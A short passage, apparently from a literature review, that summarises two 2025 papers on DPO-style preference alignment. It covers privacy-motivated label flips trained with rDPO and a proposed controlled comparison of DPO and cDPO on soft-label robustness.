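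*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) studies label flips that researchers add deliberately to protect annotators' privacy. Even where privacy didn't require it, flipping about 27% of labels and training with rDPO gave a higher win rate than plain DPO on the unflipped labels. The researchers compare this to label smoothing, but rDPO makes the opposite correction. It undoes the flips on average, so the procedure adds noise to training without lowering the target. The noise may act as a regularizer, or the difference may be chance, and the researchers plan to repeat the test on a larger dataset.

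*ADPO* (2025) criticizes earlier work for crediting soft labels with robustness without experiments that isolate their effect. The missing experiment for win rates on unaltered data is fairly simple. It would involve training models with DPO and cDPO on the same pairs with several seeds, tuning β, the learning rate and the number of steps separately for each method, and comparing the best settings on new prompts with a judge that controls for length.
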